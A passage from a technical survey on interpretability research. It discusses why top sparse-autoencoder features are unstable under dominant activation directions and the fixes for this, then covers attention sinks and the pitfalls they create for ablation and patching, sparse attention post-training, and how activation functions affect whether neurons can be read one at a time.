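| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% | 66.2% | 39.5% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.86% | 22.7% | 62.9% | 6.0% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 1.28% | 28.4% | 62.4% | 4.0% |
| Pythia-160M | 93.1% | 1.03% | 14.9% | 49.0% | 13.0% |
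| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 2.04% | 11.3% | 47.0% | 47.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 4.67% | 20.8% | 58.1% | 87.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 6.67% | 21.7% | 58.1% | 92.0% |

In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 most important features failed to recur across runs, compared with an expected 27 or so for 50 features chosen at random. One would expect the opposite, since important features should be easier to find in every run. The pattern was weaker in Llama-3.1-70B, where 56% of all features recurred, compared with 38% of the top 50.

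The problem affects only the highest-ranked features. Of GPT-2's 300 most important features, 60% recurred, a higher share than in the whole dictionary. Across all features, importance and reproducibility were weakly positively correlated in every model.

A comparison of two layers in Pythia-1.4B supports PC1 as the cause. In the middle layer, where PC1 accounted for 93% of the variance, 8% of the top 50 recurred. In the last layer, where PC1 accounted for 11%, 96% recurred.

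### How several features can rebuild one direction

A single direction has no unique sparse decomposition. Suppose the dominant direction is the first axis of a three-dimensional space and the SAE has to reconstruct $(1000, 0, 0)$. One feature with the direction $(1, 0, 0)$ and an activation of 1,000 is enough. But the features $(0.5, 0.87, 0)$ and $(0.5, -0.87, 0)$, each with an activation of 1,000, give the same sum because their second coordinates cancel. A second run may learn $(0.5, 0, 0.87)$ and $(0.5, 0, -0.87)$ instead. All three solutions have zero error and need far fewer than 64 features, so the TopK objective doesn't favour any of them. Each feature in one pair has a cosine similarity of only 0.25 with each feature in the other, so none of them counts as recurring.

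More generally, if $v$ is the dominant direction and $u$ is any direction perpendicular to it, the two features

$$d_{\pm} = \cos\theta\; v \pm \sin\theta\; u$$

reconstruct $a\,v$ exactly when each has an activation of $a/(2\cos\theta)$. Delisle and Tan used this construction to prove that infinitely many TopK SAEs reconstruct such a signal perfectly. The proof covers a single direction in isolation, so it shows that the objective leaves the choice open but doesn't predict which solution training will reach on real activations.

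In their trained SAEs, the features fell into groups by squared cosine similarity with PC1. Features below about 0.01 recurred at the ordinary rate. Each model had between 38 and 106 partially aligned features, called tiles, of which at most 2.6% recurred. Features above 0.6 recurred in every run, but five of the ten models had no such features. Tiles made up about 1% of all active features, but their share of the total ablation damage was 2 to 66 times as large. The two lowest ratios were in the Gemma models.

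The example also shows why removing a tile does so much damage. Without the first feature of the first pair, the reconstruction becomes $(500, -870, 0)$, which has a large value on an axis where the original had zero. Delisle and Tan tested this by removing only the part of each top-50 feature that lies outside PC1, which left the reconstruction of PC1 intact. In GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and two Pythia models, this caused 88% to 100% of the damage done by removing the features entirely. A feature can therefore have a high ablation score because it was cancelling another feature, rather than because it represents something the model uses.

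Part of the effect comes from using zero as the replacement value, a problem that activation patching shares. When Delisle and Tan instead replaced a feature's positive activations with others from the same feature, 83% of GPT-2's top 50 features recurred. In Pythia-1.4B only 28% did, so a better replacement value does not fully solve the problem. Leaving the first position out of the loss calculation raised GPT-2's figure from 5.5% to 70% without retraining.

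The position of the spikes also matters. Llama-3.1-8B has a PC1 share as high as GPT-2's, but its tiles fire almost only at the start token and cause less of the total damage. This probably explains why more of its top features recur.

### SAE objectives that penalise large activations

Other SAE designs control sparsity differently. JumpReLU gives every feature a threshold and sets its activation to zero below it. The older ReLU design doesn't limit the number of active features, but its training loss includes an L1 penalty proportional to the sum of feature activations. This penalty is lower for a single aligned feature than for a pair. In the example above, the total activation is 1,000 for the aligned feature and 2,000 for each pair. For a pair at angle $\theta$, the total is $|a|/\cos\theta$, which is lowest when the features point along PC1.

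Delisle and Tan compared the designs using the same training data and dictionary size. They ranked only the 1,500 features with the largest average squared activation, so the TopK figures differ somewhat from those above. The table gives the share of the top 50 features that recurred.

| Model | TopK | JumpReLU | ReLU with L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 6% | 32% | 97% |
| GPT-2 | 5.5% | 11.5% | 100% |
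| Llama-3.1-8B | 56% | 61% | 97% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 10% | 12% | 98.5% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 10% | 26% | 97% |
| Pythia-160M | 9% | 14.5% | 96.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 80.5% | 76% | 97% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 90% | 75% | 95% |

ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty solve the problem in every model, but they reconstruct activations less accurately. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained several kinds of SAE on a middle layer of GPT-2. The ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty explained 83% of the variance with about 62 active features per token, while the TopK SAE explained 89% with 64.

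Adding a small L1 penalty to TopK may avoid this loss. In GPT-2, a penalty of strength 0.3 raised the share of top features that recurred from 6% to 95%, while the content error stayed at 13.9%. Contrary to the simple argument, the SAE did not switch to one aligned feature. The number of partially aligned features grew from 65 to about 1,300, but 72% of them now recurred. The penalty also needs careful tuning, because the same strength left almost every feature inactive in a separate set of GPT-2 runs with slightly different training settings.

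A simpler method, starting one feature exactly along PC1, worked less well. It cut the typical number of tiles in GPT-2 from 65 to one and raised the recurrence of top features to 68%, but it also increased the content error from 14.9% to 16.5%.

### Removing PC1 before training or afterwards

The remedy that Delisle and Tan propose, PC1 bypass, removes the dominant direction from the SAE's input and adds it back to the output:

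$$r = (x-\mu) - \left(v\cdot(x-\mu)\right)v, \qquad \hat{x} = \hat{r} + \mu + \left(v\cdot(x-\mu)\right)v$$

where $\hat{r}$ is the SAE's reconstruction of $r$. The language model still receives the PC1 component, which it needs for its attention sinks, but the SAE no longer has to rebuild it.

In the models where the top features had been less reproducible than average, between 73% and 99.5% of them now recurred. The share that recurred rose only slightly in Gemma-2-2B, from 87% to 93.5%, and in Gemma-2-9B, from 92% to 94.5%. The content error fell from 33% to 22% in Qwen-2.5-7B, because the standard SAE had used about 63 of its 64 active features on PC1 at spiking tokens. In the other models it fell by only 1% to 5% of its previous value. Inserting the reconstruction into Qwen raised the prediction loss by 0.065 instead of 0.115, a 44% smaller increase. In other models, the increase was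 at most 11% smaller.

Bypass stores one extra number per token, but most of the gain does not depend on it. With 63 features plus the PC1 value, Qwen kept over 99% of the improvement in content error, and the three other models tested kept 68% to 80%.

An existing SAE does not need retraining. Delisle and Tan excluded every feature whose squared cosine similarity with PC1 was at least 0.01, then took the 50 most important remaining features. This removed at most 4% of the features, and between 77.5% and 96% of the new top 50 recurred. The new top features did much less damage, an average of 0.013 in GPT-2 compared with 0.097 before, but the earlier figure largely reflected the broken cancellation. Excluding features does not change the SAE or its reconstruction errors, so it helps only with choosing features.

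### Filtering, normalising and whitening the activations

Researchers can also change the training data in more general ways. Norm filtering drops tokens with very long vectors. Per-token normalisation subtracts the mean of each vector's coordinates and divides by its length. Whitening rescales the principal components so that they have roughly equal variance:

$$y_i = \frac{e_i\cdot(x-\mu)}{\sqrt{\lambda_i+\epsilon}}$$

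where $e_i$ is the $i$-th principal direction, $\lambda_i$ its variance and $\epsilon$ a small constant. Delisle and Tan undid each change before measuring the error. The table shows the content error for three seeds per method, with the bypass SAE limited to 63 active features plus the PC1 value.

| Method | GPT-2 | Pythia-1.4B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 13.7% | 22.1% | 32.3% | 19.8% |
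| PC1 bypass | 13.4% | 21.9% | 20.2% | 19.5% |
| Per-token normalisation | 13.8% | 22.2% | 47.4% | 19.5% |
| Whitening | 13.4% | 21.8% | 19.6% | 20.0% |

Norm filtering is safe only if nobody later uses the SAE on the tokens that were filtered out of its training data. When tested on all tokens, including the filtered ones, the SAE for Qwen had a content error over 250 times the variance to be explained. On ordinary tokens, filtering did about as well as bypass in three of the models, but in Qwen its content error was 34%, against 24% for bypass.

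Whitening reduced Qwen's content error slightly more than bypass did, but it more than doubled the total error because the SAE no longer prioritised PC1. *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (2025) had earlier tested whitening on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. Explained variance fell from 0.84 to 0.79 for TopK SAEs, but the accuracy of probes that used a single SAE feature rose from 75% to 81%. Sarawatula and Klindt treat the lower explained variance as a modest trade-off for better interpretability. Since PC1 holds most of the variance in both models, the drop may partly come from reconstructing PC1 less accurately, and we can't tell from their scores whether the content error rose.

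### Which uses of an SAE improve

More reproducible features are not always more useful. Delisle and Tan trained probes on 20 SAE features to classify the sentiment, topic or emotion of a text. Bypass changed the probes' average accuracy across four tasks by less than one percentage point in every model tested. PC1 contributed almost nothing to these tasks. Probes on GPT-2's full activations averaged 80.0% accuracy with or without PC1, and 38% with PC1 alone.

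Automated interpretability gave mixed results. In this test, one language model describes a feature from examples, and another uses the description to predict where the feature is active. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. When Qwen wrote the descriptions, the average score of Pythia-1.4B's 100 most important features rose from 0.55 to 0.73 with bypass. Scores also rose in GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and the other Pythia models tested, but fell from 0.84 to 0.74 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.80 to 0.76 in Gemma-2-2B. Llama's score may have been higher without bypass because a feature that is active only at the start token is easy to describe and predict.

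The benefits were clearest when the researchers used features to change a model's behaviour. They edited five of the top 50 features to make the model switch between "is" and "are" when the subject of a sentence changed number. A successful edit also had to leave the verb unchanged when only another noun changed. With the standard ranking, no edit succeeded in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen-2.5-7B. Excluding the PC1-aligned features raised the success rate to 9%, 32% and 4% respectively, and bypass raised it to 7%, 37.5% and 2%. In Gemma-2-2B, the success rate was about 64% to 65% with every method. Edits to Pythia-160M never succeeded, so the remedies don't guarantee useful features.

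For a new SAE, bypass is the best-supported choice because it reduced the content error in every model tested and added little complexity. For an existing SAE, excluding aligned features takes almost no extra work and is about as good as bypass for selecting features.

### Problems in publicly released dictionaries

Most researchers use SAEs that someone else trained. The largest collections include *Gemma Scope* (2024), which contains more than 400 SAEs for Gemma 2, and its successor Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind announced in December 2025. Delisle and Tan checked several collections by dividing the content error by the total error. A ratio near 1 means the usual score is accurate.

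The median ratio was between 1.02 and 1.05 for Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2. One reason is that the tests of Gemma Scope and Llama Scope left out start tokens, which have many of the extreme values. OpenAI's SAEs normalise each token, and when Delisle and Tan measured the error on the original activations instead, the ratio for the same GPT-2 dictionary was 10.9. Per-token normalisation can therefore make the score less misleading, although in Delisle and Tan's own experiments it lowered the content error only in Gemma-2-2B, and only slightly.

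For Gemma Scope 2, the median ratio was 2.1. For instance, one SAE in the middle layer of Gemma-3-1B had a total error of 12% but a content error of 27%. Delisle and Tan tested Gemma Scope 2 only on this model, so the ratio could differ in larger models.

Alibaba's collection, described in *Qwen-Scope* (2026), needs the most care. It contains TopK SAEs for every layer of seven Qwen models. The Qwen team filtered out activations with extremely large norms, which occurred mostly at the first token in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, but the report does not give the cutoff. When Delisle and Tan ran six of these SAEs on unfiltered text, the median ratio was 99. In one middle layer of Qwen3-8B, the content error was over 2,000%. Excluding the 0.8% of tokens with the longest vectors reduced the error to 34% and the ratio to 1.03. Users of these SAEs should therefore apply a similar filter first and not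 replace the model's activations with SAE reconstructions at the excluded tokens.

### Features that are active on many tokens

Some SAE features are active on more than a tenth of all tokens, which seems at odds with a sparse code. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether these dense features are accidents of SAE training. They removed the directions of one SAE's dense features from the activations of Gemma-2-2B. When they trained a new SAE on what remained, it learned almost no dense features. Removing the directions of an equal number of non-dense features did not have this effect, so the dense signals must come from the model itself.

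Dense features tend to occur in pairs with nearly opposite directions. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives this from the rule that feature activations cannot be negative. Under this rule, a signal that is often positive and often negative needs one feature for each sign. The pairs disappear in SAEs that allow negative activations.

In Gemma Scope, one such pair reconstructs most of PC1. This fits Delisle and Tan's finding that Gemma-2-2B had two features closely aligned with PC1, and may help explain why the top features in this model are so reproducible. Gemma's lower PC1 share, perhaps a result of its sandwich norm, probably helps too. But the advantage depends on how researchers rank features. When Delisle and Tan ranked features by gradient times activation instead of ablation damage, only 16% of the top 50 recurred in Gemma-2-9B, and bypass raised this to 46.5%.

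Most dense features have little to do with PC1, so bypassing PC1 will not remove them. Some track the position in a sentence or paragraph, and others promote words that begin with a certain letter. One pair regulates how certain the model's predictions are. Its effect shrinks when researchers hold the normalisation divisor fixed, as one would expect from the confidence neurons in GPT-2. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues could explain fewer than half of the dense features they found, and suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse ones.

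### Seed instability that remains without PC1

Bypass hardly changes how reproducible the dictionary is as a whole. Between 44% and 68% of all features recurred with bypass, and in GPT-2 the share fell slightly, from 47% to 44%. Massive activations therefore explain why the most important features were unstable, but not why so many ordinary features are.

Gerasimov and colleagues studied this wider instability by training 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 that differed only in their initial weights. Each had 16,384 features and was trained on a billion tokens. About 52% of the features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs. About 10% were unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5%. Longer training reduced the unstable share at first, but it levelled off at about 8% after ten billion tokens.

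In the study, stable features carried most of the information. Removing a group of stable features worsened the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Unstable features were active less often and mostly responded to surface patterns, such as punctuation or word fragments.

This may not contradict Delisle and Tan's finding that the most important features were the least stable. Gerasimov and colleagues removed features at random from large groups, so a few dozen tiles would barely affect their averages. PC1 was probably also less dominant in their data. If it had held 97% of the variance and the SAE had reconstructed it well, their total error of 11% would imply a content error of about 360%, which seems impossible.

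Unstable features differ between runs, but the subspaces they span are similar. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in which 20 of 100 true features lay in one plane. The SAEs recovered the plane, but the features within it reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This resembles the PC1 problem, because many sets of features can describe the same small subspace equally well. Removing one direction cannot fix this instability if there are many such subspaces.

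One remedy is to pool features from several runs and initialise a new SAE with those that recur most often. After brief further training, this SAE explained almost as much variance as a standard one and had far fewer unstable features. The drawback is having to train several SAEs first.

Reproducibility is also a useful check on automated interpretability. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, few features were stable, but automated descriptions of the features could still score highly.

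### Register tokens in vision models

Vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and process them like tokens, have a similar problem. Some background patches develop very long vectors because the model uses them to store intermediate results. Adding extra tokens, called register tokens, gives the model another place to store these results, so the patch vectors stay a normal length.

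Delisle and Tan tested this in DINOv2, a vision model from Meta. Without registers, PC1 accounted for 96% of the variance in the patch activations, and an SAE had a total error of 1.3% but a content error of 34%. In a version trained with four registers, the PC1 share was 4%, and the two errors were almost equal at 43% and 44%. Redirecting the output of 50 neurons to a register added after training also lowered the PC1 share to 4%, without retraining the model, whereas redirecting two neurons lowered it only to 76%.

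Registers made the standard score accurate, but the SAEs did not improve. The content error was higher with registers, and the share of features that recurred fell from 29% to 16% in the version trained with registers. Bypass also lowered this share, to 17%, and reduced the content error by only one percentage point. These SAEs were trained on just 512 small images, so the comparison is weak evidence of how registers would affect a large SAE. Delisle and Tan did not test registers in a language model.

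## Reading attention heads that attend mostly to the first token

An attention map shows how much weight a head puts on each earlier token, and researchers often use it to guess what the head does. In most language models the maps look alike, because most heads favour the first token. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) reports that, with the 30% threshold described earlier, 77% of heads in GPT-2 XL, 92% in Llama 2 7B and 99% in Llama 3 8B have a sink at the first token. The share in Llama 3 8B was still 91% when the input was random tokens instead of text, so the meaning of the text can't be the main cause of these sinks.

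### How a head does nothing

If no token in a text is relevant to a head and all its scores are equal, softmax makes the head add the average of all value vectors to the residual stream. A sink prevents this by taking most of the attention. If $n$ ordinary tokens have a score of 0, a sink needs a score of $\ln(19n)$ to get 95% of the attention, which is about 7.6 for 100 tokens and 9.9 for 1,000. Gu and colleagues found that the first token's keys in Llama 3 8B are shorter than other tokens' keys, so its high scores come from the direction of its keys rather than their length.

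The sink's value vector must also be short. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) points out that once attention concentrates on one token, the others have too little weight to cancel what that token contributes. Suppose the sink has a weight of $1-\epsilon$ and all other value vectors have a length of at most $B$. For the head's output to be no longer than $\delta$, the sink's value vector $v_s$ must satisfy

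$$\lVert v_s \rVert \le \frac{\delta + \epsilon B}{1-\epsilon}$$

With all the attention on the sink ($\epsilon = 0$), an output of exactly zero requires $v_s = 0$.

The table shows a made-up head that puts 95% of its attention on the start token.

| Token | Attention weight | Length of value vector | Weight × length | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start token | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.038 | 19% |
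| "Eiffel" | 0.03 | 4.0 | 0.120 | 60% |
| "Tower" | 0.01 | 3.0 | 0.030 | 15% |
| "is" | 0.01 | 1.2 | 0.012 | 6% |

The head is almost inactive. Its output has a length of at most 0.2, whereas full attention to "Eiffel" would give 4. The plain attention map suggests that the head reads the start token, but the value-weighted map shows that most of its output comes from "Eiffel". Rescaling the weighted map to percentages, as in the last column, hides how small that output is.

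*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) proposed value-weighted attention maps. They show $\lVert a_{ij} W_O v_j \rVert$, which includes the output matrix $W_O$ because it can stretch or shrink a value vector. Weighting by value also matters for tokens that get little attention. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) found that some of these tokens have very long value vectors in GPT-2. A token with a weight of 0.1 and a value vector of length 20 contributes twice as much as one with a weight of 1 and a value vector of length 1. Value-weighted maps don't show when contributions in opposite directions cancel, so a researcher should also measure the length of the head's total output.

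### Active and dormant heads

The attention a head gives to the sink can vary from token to token, so the same head can be active at some tokens and do nothing at others. Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* with a one-layer transformer trained on artificial text. In that text, the character after any of three trigger characters was a copy of the one before the trigger, and every other character depended only on the one immediately before it. The model's single head attended to the preceding character at triggers and to the start token everywhere else. Zeroing the head's output made the copying predictions worse than chance but did not affect the other predictions.

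They found a similar head in layer 16 of Llama 2 7B. On code from GitHub, it attended to various tokens, and zeroing its output clearly raised the prediction loss. On Wikipedia text, it attended to the first token, and zeroing its output had almost no effect.

Guo and colleagues also explain how training could produce this behaviour. If a head's output would only worsen a prediction, moving attention to a token with a short value vector reduces the damage. As that token receives more attention, its value vector contributes more to the output, so training shortens the vector further. In a simplified model, they proved that the sink's score grows like $\tfrac{1}{2}\log t$ with training time $t$, so training for 100 times as long multiplies the sink's weight relative to other tokens by ten. Saved versions of OLMo-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, fit this account. In layer 24,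 attention to the sink tokens rose above 90% early in training, and their value vectors shrank between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

This is good evidence that sinks let heads do nothing, which programmers call a no-op. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) also proves that, in tasks where a model must act only after a trigger, at least one layer of a softmax model must put nearly all its attention on the start token at some position without a trigger. Attention that uses ReLU instead of softmax can solve the task without a sink. Gu and colleagues likewise saw no sinks in models of up to one billion parameters that used sigmoid attention, where attention weights need not sum to one. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) describes the no-op account as the simplest explanation of sinks, but calls for extending it to sinks that form at later positions.

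### Preventing over-mixing or favouring nearby tokens

Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks keep token vectors from becoming too alike as attention mixes information between them over many layers. A head with 95% of its attention on a sink mixes in only a twentieth of what it otherwise would. To test this explanation, they changed one word in a prompt to Gemma 7B and measured how the change spread. It affected other tokens more when the prompt had no start token. However, removing a token that the model normally sees could also disturb it in other ways, so this test alone is not decisive.

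Their account predicts stronger sinks in models with more layers and longer texts. In the Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads with a strong sink rises from 46% in the 8B model to 78% in the 405B model. But Gu and colleagues saw a clear increase with size in only one of the five model families they tested, Pythia. Over-mixing across layers can't be the only cause either, because Guo and colleagues' one-layer model developed a sink.

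Sun, Canziani and colleagues describe sinks as implicit gates. If $g_i$ is the share of attention that does not go to the sink $s$, a head's output is

$$\text{output}_i = g_i \sum_{j \ne s} \frac{a_{ij}}{g_i}\, W_O v_j + (1-g_i)\,W_O v_s, \qquad g_i = 1-a_{is}$$

When $v_s$ is short, the second term is close to zero and $g_i$ scales the head's output. A no-op is the case where $g_i$ is close to zero, so the gating and no-op accounts are compatible. When the researchers gave every head an explicit gate that depended on the current activation, the share of heads with a sink fell from 46% to 6%.

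They also argue that sinks help heads concentrate on nearby tokens, because when nothing nearby is useful, a head can attend to the sink instead of spreading its attention over distant text. In their models, heads with sinks gave the rest of their attention mostly to nearby tokens. When they trained models in which only predictions with at least 1,024 or 2,048 tokens of context counted towards the loss, the share of heads with a sink fell to between 1% and 13%.

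This seems to conflict with Barbero and colleagues, who found that sinks became stronger when they trained small models on longer texts. Barbero and colleagues increased the maximum length, while Sun, Canziani and colleagues removed short contexts. That does not seem to explain the conflict, because Sun, Canziani and colleagues also varied the maximum alone, from 256 to 4,096 tokens, and the share stayed between 42% and 46%. Model size or the definition of a sink may explain the different results.

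The drop in sinks in models trained without short contexts is also hard to interpret. The researchers measured sinks on 64-token texts, so those models were tested at positions where they had never been trained to predict. Massive activations grew to more than 38,000 in some of them, which suggests that the first token still had a special role. The evidence therefore best supports the no-op account. Over-mixing and a preference for nearby tokens are possible reasons why doing nothing is useful.

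### Mistakes in ablation and patching

Before interpreting an attention map, a researcher should find its sinks. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) suggests looking for tokens that combine a high attention weight with a short value vector. This check is still necessary in models with a learned sink, an extra term that absorbs attention. DeepSeek-V4 has a learned sink, but its first token can still receive a lot of attention.

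A head can seem useless because the test text never activates it. Someone who ablated the Llama 2 head on Wikipedia alone might have removed it as redundant. Researchers should measure the length of a head's output on several kinds of text, then ablate the head on the text where its output is longest. To test whether supposedly dormant heads are inactive, *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) proposes ablating them all together on a benchmark. If they are inactive, the score should hardly change.

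Ablation can also make a dormant head look important. Suppose a researcher blocks attention to the start token in the made-up head above and lets softmax redistribute the weight. The weights of the other tokens become 20 times larger, and the limit on their combined contribution rises from 0.16 to 3.24. Any damage then comes from switching the head on. To test what the sink contributes, the researcher should keep the attention weights and set only the sink's value vector to zero. When ablating a whole dormant head, zero is a reasonable replacement for its output because the normal output is already close to zero. Using an output from a prompt where the head is active would add information that the normal output didn't contain.

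Patching is also less reliable if one of the prompts lacks a start token. In a small model that Barbero and colleagues trained with the start token always in first position, removing it raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. A missing start token also shifts every position by one. Without it, "The" is the first token in "The Eiffel Tower is in" and usually gets a massive activation, whereas with it, "The" is an ordinary second token. A patch at the same position number would then copy activations between mismatched tokens. Both prompts should therefore have the same start token and the same number of tokens. Attention to the first token should also be similar in both, and that position should be left out of the patch unless it is the subject of the study.

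Prompts made of one repeated token need extra care because the sink at the first token can disappear. Gu and colleagues found that it did so in Mistral-7B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. In these models, the copies have identical activations in every layer, so they all get massive activations and share the attention. GPT-2 XL adds a different vector at each position, and 62% of its heads kept their sink.

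### Making attention sparse after pretraining

Instead of correcting attention maps, researchers can retrain a model so that its heads attend to far fewer tokens. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, add a gate $A_{ij}$ to every pair of positions, which is either open (1) or closed (0):

$$\text{output}_i = W_O\sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\,a_{ij}\,v_j, \qquad P(A_{ij}=1) = \sigma(q_i \cdot k_j)$$

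where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The gates act after softmax, and nothing rescales the remaining weights. If all gates are closed the head adds exactly zero, so it no longer needs a sink.

Training minimises the expected number of open gates while keeping the prediction loss below a target. The pressure for sparsity automatically increases when the loss is below the target and decreases when it is above. The sparse models start from the original model's weights and also learn to imitate its predictions. The researchers retrained all the weights of GPT-2, but for OLMo-7B they used LoRA, which trains small additions to the weights and uses fewer computing resources.

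| Model | Original loss | Target loss | Open gates | Time on one H100 GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million weights) | 3.48 | 3.50 | 0.22% | 7 days |
| OLMo-7B | 2.25 | 2.29 | 0.44% | 14 days |

Both models ended within 0.01 of their target loss. Attention to the first token largely disappeared in the sparse GPT-2, except in its first few layers.

The researchers then measured how many heads the model needed for a copy task, in which it continued a repeated string of letters. They ranked heads by activation patching and kept only the highest-ranked ones active. In the sparse GPT-2, 9 heads explained 90% of the model's preference for the correct letter, compared with 61 in the original. On other tasks, the sparse versions of the two models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections between tokens.

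Sparse attention also made it easier to trace how one feature influences another. In GPT-2, the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is" activates features for "large" that raise the score of "small". Five heads carried most of this influence in the sparse model, compared with more than forty in the original. Calculating all such influences for a prompt took minutes instead of hours.

However, on two tasks, only 40% to 50% of the most important heads were the same in the sparse and original versions of GPT-2, so the sparse model is not a simplified copy of the original. Findings from a sparse model are therefore hypotheses about the original, and researchers need to confirm them by patching the original. The findings would apply directly to a deployed model only if the developer deployed the sparse version.

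A small research group has the resources to use the method, but there is little evidence of how it performs on long texts. Draye and colleagues trained GPT-2 on sequences of 64 tokens and OLMo on sequences of 512. In a preliminary test with 8,192 tokens, a sparse Llama 3.2 1B found hidden facts 91.9% of the time, compared with 91.8% for a dense version. The researchers did not report whether the sparse model's circuits were smaller.

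### Reading a head from its weights

Researchers can also study a head without running any text. If we ignore position, the score between positions $i$ and $j$ is $x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j$ divided by $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$, where $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the normalised inputs. The product $W_Q^\top W_K$ shows which directions attract attention to each other, and $W_O W_V$ shows what information the head moves. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* found that small trained heads with sinks had one dominant singular value in the query-key product, so a single direction may control whether such a head is active.

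Most current models use rotary position encoding, which makes the query-key product depend on distance. It divides queries and keys into pairs of coordinates and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. As *The Rotary Position Embedding May Cause Dimension Inefficiency in Attention Heads* (2025) shows, only the difference between the two positions remains in the dot product:

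$$q_i \cdot k_j \;\rightarrow\; x_i^\top W_Q^\top R_{j-i} W_K\, x_j$$

where $R_{j-i}$ is the rotation for that distance. Suppose a query and a key both have the value $(1, 0)$ in some pair. If the pair rotates by 1 radian per token, its contribution is 1 at distance 0 but −0.99 at distance 3. If it rotates by 0.001 radians, the contribution is still 0.54 at distance 1,000. The plain product $W_Q^\top W_K$ is therefore correct only when a token attends to itself. A sink must attract attention from any distance, so it probably relies mainly on slowly rotating pairs.

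*RoVE* (2026) notes that rotary encoding leaves $W_O W_V$ as one fixed matrix, so researchers can still tell from a head's weights what it moves. In models that rotate only some of the coordinates, *Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models* (2025) splits the attention score into a part that depends on distance and a part that depends only on content. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) shows that, under mild assumptions, a single query-key matrix can reproduce a head's attention despite rotary encoding or biases. It is simpler to calculate the query-key product at a few distances, such as 1, 10 and 100 tokens, and compare the results with recorded attention.

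Query-key normalisation adds another complication, because it rescales every query and key by its own size before the comparison. With $r_i$ and $r_j$ for the RMS of the query and the key, and the learned scalings folded into the weights, the score becomes

$$\frac{x_i^\top W_Q^\top R_{j-i} W_K\, x_j}{r_i\, r_j\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

Dividing by $r_i$ changes how concentrated the attention from position $i$ is, but not which token ranks first. Dividing by $r_j$ can change the ranking. If two keys have dot products of 6 and 4 with a query but RMS values of 3 and 1, their scores are proportional to 2 and 4, so the second key receives more attention. A researcher can't determine the ranking from the weights alone, because $r_j$ depends on the text. For a single recorded run, however, they can save both divisors and hold them fixed, as with the model's other normalisation layers.

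## Reading neurons under different activation functions

In MLP blocks, the choice of nonlinear function affects how much a researcher can learn by looking at one neuron at a time.

### Why concepts might line up with neurons

Suppose two neurons receive the inputs (1, −1). ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, turns them into (1, 0). If the inputs are first rotated by 45 degrees, they become (1.41, 0). ReLU leaves this vector unchanged, and rotating it back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). The effect of ReLU therefore depends on the choice of axes, which is why neurons, unlike the coordinates of the residual stream, form a privileged basis.

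The table compares the common activation functions. In it, $a$, $g$ and $u$ are dot products of the block's normalised input with a neuron's weight vectors, and $\Phi(a)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $a$.

| Design | Activation of one neuron | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | $\max(0, a)$ | never negative |
| GELU | $a\,\Phi(a)$ | −0.17 or more |
| SiLU, also called Swish | $a/(1+e^{-a})$ | −0.28 or more |
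| SwiGLU | $\text{SiLU}(g)\cdot u$ | any |
| Bilinear | $g \cdot u$ | any |

A ReLU neuron either adds its output direction to the residual stream or adds nothing. GELU and SiLU neurons behave almost the same way, since their negative values are small. SwiGLU and bilinear neurons can also subtract their output direction, because their negative activations can be as large as their positive ones.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Softmax Linear Units* that a privileged basis makes it plausible that concepts line up with neurons but does not guarantee it. Superposition is one possible reason why many neurons are polysemantic (active for several seemingly unrelated concepts), but *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists others. For instance, two neurons might represent two concepts along the perpendicular directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). The first neuron then responds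 to both concepts, even though there are no more concepts than neurons.

### Anthropic's SoLU experiment

In 2022, Elhage, Hume and their colleagues at Anthropic tried to make neurons more interpretable by changing the activation function. GELU is close to $a$ multiplied by a logistic function of $1.7a$. They replaced the logistic function, which looks at one neuron at a time, with a softmax over all the neurons in the layer:

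$$\text{SoLU}(x)_i = x_i\,\frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

In a layer with four neurons, the softmax linear unit (SoLU) activation function turns (4, 0, 0, 0) into about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), but (1, 1, 1, 1) into (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). A concept that occupies one neuron keeps nearly all its strength, while one spread over four neurons loses three quarters of it. Training should therefore favour giving each concept its own neuron.

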